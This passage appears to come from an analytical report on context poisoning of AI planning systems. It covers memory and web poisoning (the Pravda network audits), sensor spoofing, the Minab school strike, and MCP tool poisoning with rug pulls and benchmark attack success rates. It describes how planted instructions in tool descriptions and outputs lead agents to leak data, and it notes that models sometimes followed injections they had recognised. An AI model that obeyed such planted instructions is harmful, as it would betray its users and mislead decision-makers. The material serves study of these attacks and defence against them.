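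Competition from ordinary memories weakened the attack considerably. In another set of runs, the agent's memory held about 48 harmless conversations before the chain began, and the tasks came from all four kinds of work. The attack then affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. Letta, the worst performer under the improved instruction, had no affected tasks. However, a low share of affected tasks can still mean many compromised users. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of these chains.

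MemoryDojo tested planted instructions, which the model usually didn't obey. It didn't test false information, such as an incorrect load limit stored in memory, which the model could adopt at a rate well above 23%. The findings on storage and retrieval should carry over better to false information, because a memory system handles it in much the same way as a planted instruction.

### The Pravda network and the open web

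When a system uses the open web as its database, an attacker can poison it without having access to the system. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They have published millions of articles, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. If so, the network meets the purpose requirement in the definition of context poisoning. The evidence for that purpose is circumstantial, however, and is mainly that the sites publish so much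 for so few readers.

*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. These citations can recirculate content from sanctioned outlets such as RT. The investigators also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not mention its links to Russia.

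How often this happens is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5% from a separate audit a month later.

They put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, four times in each place, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda warned that the claims were unverified or came from disinformation outlets, but a third of them presented the Pravda version as one side of "conflicting reports". This milder failure could also matter for a planning system, because a conflicting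 report about a bridge may be enough to change the route.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as false. They attributed the citations to "data voids", topics that reputable outlets had barely covered. All 34 citations came from narrow questions on such topics that closely matched Pravda stories. They argued that if the network had succeeded in "grooming" the models, its sites should also have turned up in answers to broader questions, but they did not.

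This is good evidence that the network had not shifted the chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence against poisoning through retrieval. Such an attack targets particular questions and works best where nothing else competes for a place in the context, so a data void makes the retrieval condition easy to meet. Citation counts can't show whether the network's operators look for such gaps or fill them by accident. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that someone may create a void on purpose. Lawfare similarly distinguishes chatbots that pick up a false story because it has already spread through fringe outlets from chatbots that someone has deliberately tried to corrupt, though their answers would look the same in an audit.

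Audits from 2026 widened the range of results. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos, which analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a different Russian source that is under sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found much higher rates in October. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each.

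The choice of questions explains only part of the gap between 5% and 70%. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so its figure reflects what happens inside a data void, not how often users encounter one. But ten of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked were also narrow, and only about 11% of the answers to those ten cited a Pravda site. The audits also counted different things. "Contested" claims from any Kremlin-aligned site are a much broader category than false claims from one network, and an answer can repeat a claim without supporting it.

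Results also vary by product, which a single average for "chatbots" hides. Almost all the Pravda citations in the 2025 audit came from Microsoft's Copilot, which implies that it cited the network in roughly three out of ten of its answers. The other chatbots hardly cited it at all. Despite this high retrieval rate, Copilot seldom supported the false claims. Gemini supported them in 13.5% of its answers, more than any other chatbot in the audit, without relying on Pravda links.

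The same articles can also end up in training data, where they could change a model's weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The investigators could not test whether any model had learned from them, because the training data of the large open model they used ended in December 2023. That model could complete an older RT article almost word for word, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so presence in the archive does not prove an effect. Retrieval is easier to defend because a developer can block a known site's domain, as DFRLab points out, but blocking is less effective when Wikipedia or another respectable site has already repeated the claim.

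### From benchmark questions to a military archive

None of these experiments used a military archive. Such archives are usually smaller than the web and have fewer contributors, and staff check what goes in. Some of the findings should still apply, especially that an archive's size offers little protection against a false file on the subject being searched.

The biggest difference is access. Every laboratory study let the attacker add a document and then measured the effect. This is a fair assumption for Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of its documents. For a private database, they assume an insider. If a careful curator rejects 99 out of 100 false submissions, a 97% success rate after insertion becomes about 1% per attempt. The studies did not measure how often false documents get past a curator. That rate also varies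 within a single archive, because reports from open sources or partners may enter with less scrutiny than the staff's own. Hershkovitz argues that an attacker may not have to break into a classified system and can instead leave corrupted material where the system is likely to collect it.

Benchmark questions are also easier targets than planning questions. They are short, the attacker knows their exact wording, and each has one right answer that a program can check. A planning system writes many of its own searches as it works, so an attacker has to guess their subject and approximate wording. CorruptRAG's second version was meant to influence related questions as well as the targeted one, but the main results still come from questions known in advance.

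Other differences favour the attacker. Benchmark questions concern public facts, many of which the model will have seen in training. It has probably never read about the load limit of a minor bridge or where an enemy unit was last night, so it has no knowledge of its own to check a false report against. Even a large archive may hold only one or two documents on such subjects, which makes them a kind of data void, the condition in which the chatbot audits found the most trouble. This suggests that the adoption rate for some military questions could be higher than in the laboratory, although nobody has published a test.

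People can check an answer from a curated archive before acting on it, but Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same sources and may both "reason from the same corrupted base". If the convoy officer doubts the load limit and searches the archive herself, the false survey will probably be among the first documents she finds.

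## Manipulated sensor and report feeds

If the convoy officer stops trusting the archive, she still has the patrol feed, where the newest message is an hour old rather than several years old. An attacker has less time to exploit a feed than an archive, but may not need access to any computer. Sensors and patrols report what they observe, so an attacker can change the feed by changing what they observe.

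### False readings and false reports

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make the receiver calculate a wrong position (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal, while a spoofed one may keep giving positions that look normal.

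These errors spread to the systems that track ships and aircraft. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and most airliners use a similar system called ADS-B. Neither system verifies that a broadcast is true. A tracking feed can therefore contain a false position because a crew sent one on purpose, or because someone spoofed the crew's receiver without their knowledge.

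In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and the maritime data company Windward suspected interference with the ship's satellite navigation. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. Tracking data showed one tanker, the *Front Eagle*, on land in Iran two days before it collided with another tanker in the Gulf of Oman. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement, so false positions may have played no part in the collision.

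Interference like this gives wrong data to a planning system that reads ship positions, whatever the intent behind it. It is not context poisoning if the people causing it only wanted to confuse drones and missiles. A tanker shown on dry land is easy to filter out, but a ship shown two kilometres from its true position would look plausible.

Decoys, like the inflatable tank described earlier, mislead a sensor that is working correctly. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

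Human reports can be false because the reporter is lying or because someone has lied to the reporter. A patrol leader who asks a lorry driver about the road ahead and types in the answer may unknowingly pass on an enemy's story. Altered images can also come from outside sources. An attacker would have to get into the systems that store or transmit a military's own satellite pictures to change one, but would need only an account to post a doctored photograph on social media. The targeting system in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' scenario reads both kinds of source.

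### When agreement is evidence

The usual protection against a bad feed is to compare it with others. Data fusion combines several feeds into one estimate of the situation. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a system that does this with radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources.

Fusion works well when the feeds fail for different reasons. Fog blinds a camera but hardly affects radar, and a wooden launcher that looks right in a photograph gives off no engine heat. An attacker then has to fake several kinds of evidence consistently. But if the feeds share a weakness, the attacker may only have to exploit that.

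The size of the difference can be worked out for the northern road. Suppose the planner starts with a probability of 0.2 that the road is blocked. Each patrol reports either "blocked" or "open" and is right 80% of the time. A report of a blockage is then four times as likely if the road is blocked (0.8) as if it is open (0.2), and this factor of 4 is the report's likelihood ratio. Writing $B$ for "blocked", $\bar B$ for "open" and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ for the reports, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a blockage:

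$$\frac{P(B\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(\bar B\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\bar B)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i\mid B)}{P(r_i\mid \bar B)}$$

The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. One report of a blockage multiplies them by 4 and makes them even, a probability of 50%. Three reports multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the actual state of the road. If the road is open, for example, one patrol's mistake must not make another's more likely. If all three patrols are repeating what the same lorry driver told them, the second and third reports add no information, and the probability stays at 50%. A planner that multiplied anyway would assign a 94% probability to a blockage based on one driver's account, and an attacker would need to deceive only that driver.

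Often nobody knows whether the reports share a weakness. Suppose the patrols are independent, but there is a 10% chance that someone controls the radio channel and makes every message read "blocked" whether or not the road is blocked. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Reports, all of a blockage | Independent | All repeating one source | Independent, with a 10% chance that someone controls the channel |
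|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 33% |

A small chance of tampering removes most of the benefit of the second and third reports. With ten identical reports, the probability of a blockage falls. Even if the road were blocked, ten honest patrols that are each right 80% of the time would all report a blockage only about one time in nine, so ten identical messages suggest that someone may be controlling the channel.

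A language model does not do this calculation unless a developer builds it into the system. It receives the three messages as text, and if the software has not recorded where each patrol got its information, the model cannot determine whether the patrols heard from one driver or three. This is one reason developers check sources before reports reach the model.

People have also mistaken several reports from one source for independent confirmation. In the Second World War Juan Pujol, a double agent working for Britain, sent the German intelligence service reports from 27 sub-agents whom he and his British handler had invented. Agreement among those agents was worthless as evidence because they were all part of one operation. When this happens by accident, intelligence officers call it circular reporting. For example, a rumour appears in a social media post, a patrol message quotes the post,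 and a summary quotes the patrol message, so the planner receives three reports of the same rumour.

### How many bad sources a system can tolerate

When sources are independent, an attacker can corrupt fewer of them at once, but a determined attacker may corrupt several separately. Two classical results in engineering and computer science give limits on how many corrupted sources a system can tolerate.

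Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi published the first in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014). They considered a physical system with $p$ sensors whose state, such as position and speed, changes over time according to known linear equations. An attacker picks $q$ of the sensors and can replace their readings with anything. The true state can be recovered in every case only if

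$$q<\frac{p}{2}$$

For example, four rangefinders might measure the distance to a bridge, with two giving 5 kilometres and two giving 9. The attacker may have corrupted either pair, and the readings would be the same in both cases, so no analysis can find the true distance. Adding a fifth, uncorrupted rangefinder would make the true distance the majority reading, by three to two.

Recovering the true state requires that fewer than half the sensors be corrupted, but that is not always enough. If only one of five sensors measures the depth of a river, corrupting that one makes the depth unrecoverable. When up to $q$ sensors may be corrupted, the state can be recovered if and only if the sensors left after removing any $2q$ of them are still enough to determine it.

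The result also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and, in its basic form, that uncompromised sensors make no errors. These assumptions fit a truck's navigation system fairly well, but not an enemy commander's intentions, which follow no known equation. The limit therefore applies best to the lower levels of a planning system, where software turns readings into positions and speeds.

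The second result covers parties that have to reach a common decision by sending messages to one another. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease set it out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who then compare what they have received. Some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors who can tell different people different things. All the loyal lieutenants must end up following the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. If the messages are unsigned, a group of $n$ members with $m$ traitors can guarantee this only if

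$$n>3m$$

One traitor therefore requires a group of at least four, and two traitors require seven.

A group of three cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant "go", but the second lieutenant says the commander told him "wait". Either the commander is a traitor who sent different orders, or the second lieutenant is a traitor who is lying about his order. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot safely choose what to do.

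The limit depends on the traitors' ability to lie about what others told them. When Lamport, Shostak and Pease allowed unforgeable signatures, the loyal members could agree however many traitors there were. Both versions assume that the receiver knows who sent each message, that members can notice a missing message, and that every message arrives unaltered, an assumption that jamming breaks.

A system that collects all its readings in one place, as Maven does, is closer to the setting of the 2014 result. The 1982 result fits several headquarters or AI agents with separate feeds that must coordinate without a trusted centre. Agreement is also a weaker goal than accuracy. If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants may all follow the same disastrous order. A patrol leader fooled by a lorry driver will sign a false report in good faith.

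In practice, it is also hard to know which sources to count as independent. Five navigation receivers that use the same satellite signals are five sensors in an inventory, but a spoofer may be able to mislead all of them at once. The same problem arises when five databases copy an entry from a sixth.

### The school in Minab

An error of this kind can occur without an attacker. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the data behind the strike, so it was not context poisoning, but it is an unusually well-documented example of the consequences of one wrong entry in a military database.

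Estimates of the death toll have come down somewhat since the first weeks. Iranian authorities initially reported at least 175 dead, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* noted in March. In late November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gave a figure of 156 dead, including 120 children. Yeung's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026) attributed the same figures to Iranian officials as a minimum. The most detailed count comes from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks conflicts. It identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

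#### An outdated label

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, reportedly used that label to draw up the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

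Other parts of the US government apparently had better information. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that not enough other staffs and agencies learned of it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNN, adds that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the targeting database. In the earlier notation, the correction was missing from $W$, so the software could not have found it however well it selected from $W$.

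CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry more general alerts about out-of-date intelligence, but that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published its own account, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the satellite images.

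Several people, including military lawyers, should have reviewed the target before the launch. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have revealed the error. More reviewers relying on the same label would not have added independent confirmation, just as the patrols added none by repeating what one lorry driver said.

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images from different dates, but only do so if they notice an anomaly. Reviewers working from old information had little reason to ask, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

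The military also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that cuts to the office under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped efforts to update it.

#### How people traced the error

Reporters and investigators outside the military first tried to establish who had fired. Bellingcat, an investigative group, worked out the location of a video showing a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base on the same day. Munitions experts found that fragments in photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them. Satellite images from different years then showed when the school was separated from the base, and so how old the label was. On 11 March, less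 than two weeks after the strike, the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry blamed outdated target data.

Officials inside the military had similar answers even sooner. Cohen's sources said the first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. The third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the underlying failures went back years.

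That investigation reached Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

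President Trump has denied US responsibility but also conceded that old intelligence might have been to blame. He also suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Because convincing forgeries exist, people can more easily dismiss genuine images they dislike, which makes errors harder to trace even when nobody has forged anything.

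#### The dispute over AI

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. The base was a fixed target, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Officials quoted by the New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. However, Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Later media reports summarised by O'Connor also mention over-reliance on AI.

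Just Security takes a position between the two, arguing that if Maven or a similar tool took in the DIA's old labels without verifying them, the software did not create the error but may have given it a "false aura of analytical confidence". A planner that accepts such a label will also tend to use it in later steps, such as estimating civilian harm.

These accounts all trace the strike to information about the building that was years out of date, but they differ on what the software then did with the site. The public evidence is not enough to settle this. Doing so would probably require the system's logs, including what it displayed to the officers who approved the target.

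Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He may be right about the technology, but a tool reportedly did detect the change, and its findings led to no action. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies current practice.

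### Data as a military target

An adversary could try to produce a similar error deliberately. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that as militaries rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy. It notes that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. The more decisions a military bases on such systems, the more its enemies gain from falsifying the data those systems use.

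The Minab strike supports part of this argument, because one wrong label got past several layers of review with no false report to back it up. The strike does not show that an outsider could have inserted the label, since the DIA's database is presumably much better protected than a ship's radio broadcast. An adversary could probably more easily falsify the sources that feed such a database, or change a site and rely on slow updates to keep the old label in place.

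Bresnick and Probasco also think the implications for civilian uses of data could be profound. Military systems draw on many sources made mainly for civilians, such as maps, commercial satellite images, social media and the positions ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Anyone who corrupts these sources to mislead an enemy also misleads everyone else who depends on them. The ships in the Gulf had to navigate with disrupted signals whether or not they were the intended target.

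Civilian data also helps to protect civilians in war. The Minab school had been online for years and, according to Reuters, appeared in Iranian business listings. A reviewer who had searched for it might have saved it. But if armies come to expect enemies to falsify public records, they will have a reason to discount a listing that identifies a building as a school. The law of war requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian if they are in doubt, but this can help only if the reviewer has seen something that raises doubt.

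The law gives the data itself less protection. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, most of the experts concluded that data is not an "object", so the ban on attacking civilian objects does not cover it. A minority disagreed, partly because this leaves essential civilian records exposed. Under the majority's view, falsifying a map of schools would count as an attack only if someone could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage physical things.

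## Compromised tools and tool outputs

The convoy plan also relies on the travel-time tool, which an outside company runs. The model cannot check how the tool calculates travel times, so anyone who corrupts the tool can influence the choice of road.

### Description, output and code

An attacker can corrupt a tool in its description, its output or its code.

The model reads the description of every connected tool before it chooses one, so a poisoned description can affect requests that have nothing to do with the tool. If someone hid an instruction about bridges in the travel-time tool's description, the model would read it even when the officer asked about ferries and needed no driving time.

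Poisoned output affects fewer requests, but the model receives it in response to a query it has just sent. An uncompromised tool can also return poisoned output, as when a search tool fetches a web page that an attacker has corrupted.

The model never reads the tool's code. Corrupted code can return a false driving time, which poisons the model's context. It can also return the correct time while secretly sending the convoy's route to someone else. This leak is not context poisoning, because the plan stays the same, but it may endanger the trucks more than a wrong driving time would.

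### Changes after approval

The agency presumably checked the travel-time tool before connecting it, but the tool can change afterwards. If the tool runs on the provider's server, the provider can change the code at any time and sends the tool's description again whenever the planning system connects. If the agency has installed the tool on its own computers, an update can replace the program. The tool's name in the settings stays the same in both cases. Researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull". *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a recognised class of attack on MCP, along with swapping a tool or its version in a public registry.

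The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, describes a standard that spread faster than its security model developed. Authentication, the check on who is connecting, is optional in MCP, and many developers leave it out. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which about 41% had no authentication. Some servers require the user's consent at the start, but NSA found that an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without asking again. Users often do not learn of the change. The standard's documentation states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

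The NSA describes how researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and a harmful one later, and the planning software then handed over the user's messages. The NSA also describes software that confuses two tools with the same name, which can let an outsider's tool replace a trusted one.

When several agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and a later agent may mistake text that an earlier agent merely passed on for an instruction. In the convoy example, the agent that picks the road might copy a comment from the travel-time tool into its summary, and the agent that assigns drivers might then follow the comment as if the officer had written it. The NSA therefore advises developers to treat every output as untrusted, even from a tool they have already vetted.

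A rug pull reached real users in September 2025. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, announced that someone had published a fake MCP server under its name on npm, a public store of software packages. By Postmark's account, the publisher built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Koi Security, the firm that discovered the change, reported about 1,500 downloads a week, though a download does not prove that anyone sent email through the package. The publisher removed the package from npm, but this did not affect copies already installed. Postmark told users to uninstall it, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

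The fake server only stole information, but it had full control over what it returned, so the same update could have introduced false outputs to mislead a model. Checking its description would not have revealed the change, which was in the code, and the emails still reached their intended recipients.

Ordinary software flaws can also give an attacker access. NSA's real-world examples include MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development. It accepted unverified input, which let an attacker run code through it. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, and NSA names no victim.

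### Measurements on poisoned tools

Three studies have measured how often models follow instructions planted in tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) focused on tool descriptions. It added tools with poisoned descriptions to a set of 353 genuine tools from 45 public MCP servers. The added tools never ran. An attack succeeded if a poisoned description led the model to request a harmful action from a genuine tool. Such a request looks less suspicious than a call to an unknown tool.

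The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with a 72.8% attack success rate. Models very rarely refused openly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that made the model do something unrelated (26.7% to 36.7%). Wang and colleagues also showed that planted behaviour can stay inactive until a chosen condition is met.

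The researchers then took planted instructions that an older benchmark had placed in tool outputs and put them in tool descriptions instead. The moved instructions succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases, on a model that followed 41.8% of MCPTox's own attacks. The researchers suggest that a tool output stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a tool description is one of many. A test of one route is therefore weak evidence about the other.

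Larger models and models with reasoning switched on were often more vulnerable. The evidence on reasoning is quite strong, because the same Qwen3 models can be tested with and without it. Switching it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes tested. The evidence on size is more mixed. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. Wang and colleagues think capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

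*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks through tool outputs as well as tool descriptions. It runs real tools, both benign and malicious, and judges an attack's success by what happened in the agent's workspace, such as whether a file changed. Across 2,000 cases, 12 attack types and 10 models, the average attack success rate was 40.35%. The table gives the rates in percent for four of the attack types.

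| Model | Instruction in a description | Tool asks for data it does not need | Output pretends to come from the user | Honest tool fetches a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 0.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 95.0 | 91.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 92.5 | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 36.3 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
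| Average of all ten | 20.2 | 76.5 | 45.7 | 20.0 |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool outputs disguised as user messages, but it followed about half of the instructions in tool descriptions. GPT-4o-mini had nearly the opposite weakness. Most models readily gave a tool information that it did not need, perhaps because filling in a form is a normal part of using a tool.

Zhang and colleagues also found that better models tended to be more vulnerable, partly because most of the attacks need a model that can use tools competently. A model that fails at everything will fail at the attacker's task too. To correct for this, they multiplied the share of user tasks that a model completed while under attack, $U$, by the share of attacks that failed:

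$$N=U\times(1-A)$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of the ten models, 19.7%, but it completed only 34.1% of its tasks and scored 0.27. GPT-5 had the best score, 0.53, completing 84.3% of its tasks despite an attack success rate of 37.2%.

Shaikh and Montaruli published the most recent of the three studies in November 2026. They tested whether the framework, the software library that connects a model to its tools, offers any protection. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in each of 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and one direct connection to the model), for a total of 9,720 combinations. The agent had access to a file containing a planted secret, and most scenarios tried to make it send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

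The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a verdict. In 255 runs, or about 3%, the secret demonstrably arrived. Most of the other successes could not have delivered the secret, because the model had only opened the file or had called a dummy tool that sent nothing. A second full set of runs gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first.

The choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two others did better by accident, because Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call. None of them inspected descriptions for planted instructions or compared a new description with the one the user had approved.

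Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would first have to control the MCP server, and that its documentation tells developers to treat these servers as trusted. That rule is reasonable for a server the developer runs, but it offers little protection against a rug pull, in which a server turns malicious after the user has trusted it.

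Models differed far more than frameworks, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's three newest models in the study were all below 2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. The Anthropic results go against the earlier finding that more capable models are more vulnerable, but Mistral's models fit it, with 34.3% for a small model and 43.7% for a much larger one. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that how a company trains its models probably matters more than their size. They also caution that a model may do well partly because it was trained on similar published attacks.

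Recognising a prompt injection does not always stop a model from following it. In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the planted text as an injection and followed it anyway.

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in the later cross-framework study. MCPTox counted the tool calls that a model wrote, while the cross-framework study counted only those that the software carried out. The scenarios also differed, and the model versions may have too.

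### How well current models resist

The newest detailed figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the test attacks may resemble those the model was trained on. In November OpenAI released a successor, described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

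Indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, are much harder to resist than direct attacks typed by a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, also evaluated Astra, using 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. With safeguards on and 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether its models would obey strangers' messages to other agents, which is close to NSA's concern about agents working in sequence. The models had access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the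 time, while Astra sometimes used the board but never followed them.

Anthropic's recent models also resist prompt injection well. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model's behaviour, with 200 attempts per scenario. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the next versions, reports that they resist indirect injection even better.

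The three tool studies tested only older or smaller Google models. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 59.7% of the attacks in MCPTox and 30.3% in MCP Security Bench. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, followed 4.1% in the cross-framework study. These figures are not a good guide to Google's current Gemini models.

The gap between 0.21% and 8.5% for the same OpenAI model comes partly from the number of attempts. If an attack on scenario $s$ succeeds with probability $p_s$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the expected share of $S$ scenarios in which at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

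$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_s)^n\right]$$

If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 3% of scenarios. Gray Swan's figure is higher, probably because Gray Swan used different attacks, selected from competitions in which people tried to break AI agents.

Anthropic's test figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the effects of attempts, tools and safeguards more clearly. The blog SuperAlign reproduces them.

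| What the agent was doing | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with a limited set of terminal tools | Off | 200 | 0% |
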